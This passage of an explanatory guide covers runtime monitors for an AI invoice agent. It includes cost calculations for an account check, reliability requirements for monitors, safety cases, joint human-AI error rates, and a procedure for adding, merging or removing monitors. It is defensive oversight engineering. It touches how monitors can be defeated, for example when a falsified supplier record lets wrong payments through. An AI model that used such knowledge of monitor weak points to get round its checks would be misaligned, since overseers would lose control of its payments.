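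| M₁ | Wrong payments that the check misses because of a shared cause, such as a falsified supplier record | 0.5 a year |
| F | Other payments that the agent tries to send to the wrong account | 20 a year |
| q₁ | Probability that the check has a fault that causes misses | 0.01 |
| c₂ | Cost of holding a correct payment | €50 |
| M₂ | Correct payments held because of a shared cause, such as a typing error in the records | 10 a year |
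| G | Correct payments held each year if the check has a fault of that kind | 100 a year |
| q₂ | Probability that the check has a fault that causes needless alarms | 0.01 |

The misses cost €5,000 × 0.7, or €3,500 a year, and the needless alarms cost €50 × 11, or €550. Without the check, all 20.5 wrong payments would go through and cost €102,500. Most of the remaining loss comes from the records, so the company would gain more from protecting them than from verifying the check's code again.

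The formula covers faults in the check but not weaknesses in its rule. If 60 suppliers a year really change banks, the check will hold 60 correct payments while working as designed, at a further cost of €3,000. Littlewood and Rushby treat separately the question of how well the monitored condition matches the event it stands for. The match varies from case to case, so the assessor has to measure how often the two don't match.

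Littlewood and Rushby apply the same distinction to American Airlines Flight 903, where the monitor worked as designed but a high roll rate was a poor sign of a faulty data connection. They conclude that this monitor was probably the wrong solution and suggest alternatives such as checksums, extra digits that reveal whether data have changed in transit. When a needless alarm can do serious harm, they want the chance that the monitor has a fault that causes one to be as low as one in a million, unless tests show that even a faulty monitor would seldom raise one.

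### Monitors for extremely reliable systems

A catastrophic failure in flight-critical electronics should happen no more than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or 10,000 years for a fleet of 100 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year. In *Monitoring Distributed Real-Time Systems*, a report for NASA, Goodloe and Pike (2010) added that proving the full code of an industrial system correct was also impractical. They therefore looked at monitors as a further source of confidence, but left open whether monitors would make such systems more reliable.

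Fault management can remove healthy parts of a system without acting on the faulty one, as it did before a Space Shuttle launch. Four computers were comparing their data and voting out any computer that seemed faulty. A diode failed in a unit that passed sensor data to them, and the unit began sending bad data to some of the computers. The system voted out one healthy computer and, three seconds later, another. A third healthy computer dropped out when the unit's test equipment was queried, which left only one running. Engineers stopped the launch and replaced the unit.

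Goodloe and Pike set four requirements for a monitor to benefit a system:

- Functionality: the monitor doesn't change what the system does unless the system breaks its specification.
- Schedulability: it doesn't make the system miss deadlines.
- Reliability: the system is at least as reliable with the monitor as without it.
- Certifiability: adding it doesn't require major changes to the system's code, because the assessor would then have to evaluate the system again.

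The reliability requirement allows a monitor to cause some failures as long as it prevents more. A late payment does less harm than a lost one, so the invoice company has to compare the harm from these failures rather than just count them. Certifiability is easier to achieve with checks that sit outside the agent. The account check reads payment requests without changing the agent's instructions. A monitor that added warnings to the agent's prompt could change how the agent behaves on every task.

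Monitors can also supply part of the evidence for certification, which Rushby defines as a judgement that using a given system in a given setting won't pose unacceptable risks. Traditional standards prescribe how to develop software and what evidence to collect, but often leave unclear which claim the evidence supports. A safety case states the claims, the evidence and the argument that connects them. Rushby writes the argument in the form

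A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

If the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold, one can prove that the system S meets the requirement R. Monitors can then check some of the assumptions while the system operates. If R is "no money reaches an unlisted account", one assumption is that only two authorised employees can change the supplier records. A monitor could report every change made by anyone else. Recording the report and asking an employee to investigate might be enough, because the report wouldn't prove that money had reached an unlisted account.

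Rushby calls this "runtime certification". Some of the evidence then comes from operation, but an assessor still has to certify the monitor beforehand. Goodloe and Pike note that the idea depends on the monitors being free of faults. That is much easier to argue for a monitor that makes a short comparison than for one that is a language model.

The safety case also needs numbers, but *CUBICS* (2026) points out that monitors typically report only whether a condition holds, without giving a failure probability or its uncertainty. The company can get some of this information by counting the payments that the check stops. If its safety case assumes that the agent tries to pay the wrong account 20 times a year, and the check stops 15 such payments in one month, the assumption is almost certainly wrong. The company should then revise the safety case, even though the check stopped every wrong payment.

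### Trusting the AI or the checks around it

There are two broad ways to justify using an AI component in a system that can do harm. One is to collect enough evidence about the component to trust it. The other is to assume that it may fail at any time and trust mainly the simple monitors around it.

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) approach AI safety through the engineering of critical systems such as aircraft flight control. Engineers of such systems expect to understand almost completely how a system works and what its hazards are, but nobody understands a large language model that well. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they object that attention is shifting from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI". They want assurance directed instead at the whole system in which the AI operates.

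The argument for trusting simple checks is strongest when someone can state the dangerous outcome exactly. The evidence for the account check also remains valid when the language model changes, but the evidence about the agent may not. If the company shows that the agent's failure rate is below one in 10,000 and then updates the model, it may have to repeat all 30,000 tasks.

Simple checks can't judge some things, such as whether a refusal email is fair. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a choice between rule-based monitors, which offer formal guarantees but miss many new kinds of failure, and AI monitors, which have the same reliability problems as the agents they supervise. It calls for designs in which the monitor's failures are independent of the agent's. Simple checks also need a safe response to trigger, and an aircraft in flight may not have one.

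Testing the AI component is therefore necessary for some claims, and it may be enough where failures do little harm. Littlewood and Rushby consider random testing feasible for failure rates down to about one in 10,000, if the test cases match real use and someone can reliably tell which results are correct. Testing to that level is about enough for a fault like an unfair email that the company can withdraw, but not for one that could empty the company's bank account.

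*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) combines the two views for groups of self-driving vehicles that travel in convoy. Its method estimates how far to trust the machine-learning component by measuring how much current data differs from the training data. A Bayesian network, a diagram of causes with probabilities attached, then combines this estimate with other possible causes of failure, and the vehicles can adapt as the risk changes. The method does not treat the component's reliability as fixed, but its estimate depends on the component's behaviour changing in step with its data.

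The invoice company can use the account check to support its claim about unlisted accounts, and tests and sampling to support its claim about fair emails. But it can't treat the near-perfect account check as evidence about the emails.

Under either view, people have to understand the evidence well enough to act on it. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, warns that automated tools can produce coherent safety documents that nobody really understands, and that people tend to overrate their grasp of a complex system until they have to explain it step by step. He proposes a "Personal Understanding Statement", in which each person involved in a decision sets out what they understand so that others can challenge it. The proposal is at an early stage, but the company could try a small version in which the manager, before approving a monitor, explains what happens from when an alarm sounds until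 the payment is released or cancelled. If the manager can't, the monitor or its documentation is probably too complicated.

### Measuring people and AI together

When a person also checks the work, joint failure depends on the person's mistakes too. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) argues that tests of AI agents should measure the combined reliability of the agent and the person. One example is LabSafety Bench, which tests how well AI models recognise laboratory hazards. Its developers judged current models unsafe to deploy because none exceeded 70% accuracy. Radpour replies that a model with 70% accuracy can still help a researcher who misses different hazards.

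Radpour calculates that if a person finds 80% of the hazards and an AI finds 70%, together they miss only 6% (0.2 × 0.3). This assumes that their misses are independent. Without that assumption, the joint miss rate could be anything from 0% to 20%. For example, it is 10% if the AI misses half of the hazards that the person misses. Radpour calls linked errors the most dangerous case, but his table doesn't include them.

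The person's performance may also change once they start using the AI. Suppose someone who found 80% of the hazards alone relies on the AI and now finds only 60%. If the AI catches half of what the person misses, together they miss 20%, the same as the person did alone. The combination can work well in practice, as in a medical study cited by Radpour in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. But showing this requires measuring people while they use the AI, because it can't be worked out from their separate accuracy figures.

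The company could measure the combination by planting 100 errors in refusal emails and recording who finds each one. The table shows a possible result.

| | Clerk finds the error | Clerk misses the error |
|---|---|---|
| AI checker finds the error | 60 | 10 |
| AI checker misses the error | 20 | 10 |

The clerk finds 80 errors and the checker 70, as in Radpour's example, but together they miss 10 instead of 6. The clerk should see the checker's comments during the trial if they will work that way later. A separate trial without the checker would show whether the clerk has become less attentive. The drop in missed errors between the two trials measures the checker's value, but the needless comments that the clerk had to read count against it.

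### Add, simplify, merge or remove

The company can now decide about each monitor in four steps:

1. It writes down what the monitor is for. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and similar systems, recommends specifying the assumption or limit to watch, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to resolve the alarm.
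2. It runs the system with and without the monitor on the same realistic failures, and counts those that only this monitor catches.
3. It looks for causes that could defeat both the monitor and the agent, and for harm that the monitor could do if it stopped or raised a needless alarm.
4. It compares the losses prevented with the cost of needless alarms, running the monitor and assessing it after each update.

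The second step matters because a monitor can have a good detection rate and still add nothing. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tested monitors for a vision system that helps aircraft land. A monitor for operating conditions and one for unfamiliar images together reduced the remaining hazard from 0.202 to 0.127. Their availability cost was 0.275, because they often rejected images that the vision system could have handled. On corrupted images, a third monitor added almost nothing to the one for unfamiliar images. Such results depend on the order in which monitors are counted, because a failure that two monitors would catch is credited to the first. The company should therefore remove each monitor in turn from the full set and measure how much worse the others perform without it.

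| Decision | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Add | The monitor catches failures that nothing else catches, and the losses it prevents exceed its full cost |
| Simplify | It catches such failures, but an assessor can't establish how often it misses them, or it raises too many false alarms |
| Merge | Two monitors use the same data and trigger the same response |
| Remove | Other checks catch nearly everything it catches, or it does more harm than good |

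The company should add the account check. With the invented figures above, it saves about €95,000 a year after subtracting the cost of needless holds, so it would be worthwhile even if assessment and upkeep took €10,000 of that. The check's weak point is the supplier records, so the company could require a second employee to approve every change of account after calling the supplier on a number already on file. The agent should not have permission to edit the records.

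The two date checks are good candidates for merging. Both compare the parsed date with the day of arrival and hold the payment. A single rule, that an invoice must be between 0 and 45 days old when it arrives, catches the same failures and raises the same false alarms. The system then has six components instead of seven and 15 possible pairs instead of 21. The company should still keep the monthly supplier statement separate from the account check. Both can reveal a misdirected payment, but the statement comes from outside the company, so it can expose a payment that a falsified record let through.

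Repairing the date parser would do more good than either arrangement. In the earlier audit example, the merged check would then have only 3 of the 12 wrong dates left to catch. The check may still be worth keeping because it takes so little compute, but swapped dates would no longer be a fair test of it, so the company would have to seed misread digits and dates that the language model has altered.

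The email checker needs simplifying. Exact checks can cover the amounts and any promised refund, leaving the language model only narrower questions, such as whether the email gives the same reason for refusal that the agent recorded. A clerk would still review a random sample of the model's verdicts.

A monitor such as the confidence check on the document sorter is a good candidate for removal if a trial shows that it mostly catches the same mistakes as the check for unfamiliar documents. Suppose the company tests both on 60 documents that the sorter mislabeled. The check for unfamiliar documents flags 40 of them. The confidence check flags 25, but 23 of those are among the 40, so it adds only two. It also raises 90 false alarms a month, each of which takes a clerk ten minutes to review. If the sorter mislabels five documents a month, the clerk spends about 90 hours on false alarms for each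 additional mistake the confidence check catches.

Two in 60 is an uncertain estimate, and the true share could be as high as about 10%. Even then, each additional error caught would take 30 hours, and the company would probably find the mistake in the supplier's monthly statement anyway. The company could first run the confidence check for a few months without holding any documents, while a clerk compares its log with errors found in other ways. If the check would have caught hardly any of them, the company can switch it off.
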